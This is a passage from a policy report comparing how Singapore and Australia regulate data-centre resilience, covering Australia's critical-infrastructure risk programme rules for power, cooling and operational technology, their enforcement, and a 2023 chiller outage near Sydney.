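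One way to do that is to run the halls warmer, but this leaves staff less time to act when the chillers stop. The two licences could therefore conflict at the same site. One authority sets both requirements, so it can at least check for such conflicts.

### Australia's risk programme

Australia has regulated some data centres under its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 since Parliament widened the Act in 2021. Coverage depends on the customer, and there is no size test. A data centre is a critical asset if its operator mainly uses it to sell data storage or processing to a government body, or to the owner of another critical asset, such as a major hospital, whose "business critical data" it holds. Such data includes personal information about at least 20,000 people and data needed to run the customer's asset.

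The operator must also know that it holds such data, so the Act requires the customer to tell it. This is a sensible answer to the problem of unwitting operators, which techUK raised in Britain.

Operators of these data centres must have a written risk management programme, under rules made in 2023. The programme has to deal with cyberattacks, staff, suppliers, and physical and natural hazards, and reduce the serious risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Some of the risks that the rules list apply directly to power and cooling:

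- a stoppage or major slowdown of the asset;
- interference with operational technology (OT) that the asset needs in order to work;
- remote access to the systems that control or monitor it.

An operator can therefore tell without legal advice whether its building management system counts. The European Commission's regulation does not mention OT, and the UK Bill leaves such detail to later rules and the CAF. The Australian rules also count heatwaves as natural hazards and include contractors among critical workers, so an operator may have to vet a chiller engineer before granting access to the controls.

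The cyber part is weaker than this suggests, because an operator can meet it by following one of several recognised frameworks, including the lowest level of the government's "Essential Eight". Much of the Essential Eight covers measures for office computers, such as restricting macros in documents. It would do little to protect a chiller controller, so that protection has to come from addressing the listed risks about OT and remote access.

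The Department of Home Affairs enforces the Act. Each year the operator's board must approve a report on the programme and send it to the department. If a hazard had a significant impact during the year, the report must identify it and assess how well the programme dealt with it. Since 2024 the department has also been able to order an operator to correct a seriously deficient programme. Fines are small by British standards. The maximum for a company with no programme is in the hundreds of thousands of Australian dollars. In a serious incident, ministers can direct the operator to act.

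Only cyber incidents require urgent reporting, within 12 hours for the most serious and 72 hours for others. A closed valve like the one in Singapore would appear only in the annual report. Those annual reports could still become the best evidence anywhere on whether such duties work, because they cover physical failures and what the programme achieved. But operators submit them in confidence, and the government has not published an analysis showing that failures have become rarer.

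Operators had until 17 August 2023 to adopt a programme. On 30 August, a voltage dip stopped the chillers at a Microsoft data centre near Sydney. Microsoft later explained that most did not restart because their pumps had not received a signal to run, and that the three people on site were too few to restart them by hand in time. Almost the same fault stopped the cooling at Google's Dutch site three years later. The Sydney outage is weak evidence of whether the Act works, because the Act had barely taken effect. Providers with the highest level of government hosting certification are also exempt from the programme, and Microsoft may have been one of them.

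### Size or customers

Singapore selects data centres mainly by size and Australia by customer, so the two laws can produce almost opposite results. The table applies each law to three hypothetical sites.

| | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| A 4 MW colocation site that mainly stores records for a major hospital | Energy efficiency licence only | Covered, once the operator knows about the records |
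| A 40 MW colocation site used only by film studios | Covered by the resilience duties | Not covered |
| A 300 MW campus where an AI company trains its own models | Apparently covered | Not covered |

Australia's test is better at identifying a small building that matters to a hospital. Much like NIS2, it does not cover the training campus, because the owner sells no data storage or processing from it. Singapore's test, as Lee describes it, depends on how much power the equipment needs, not on who uses it, so the campus would need a licence.

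That is unlikely to matter much in practice. Singapore has about 1.6 GW of data centre capacity, and it split the 200 MW it awarded in August 2026 among four operators, so it has little room for a 300 MW campus. Australia has far more land, and Lee reports that it is working on legislation for data centres.
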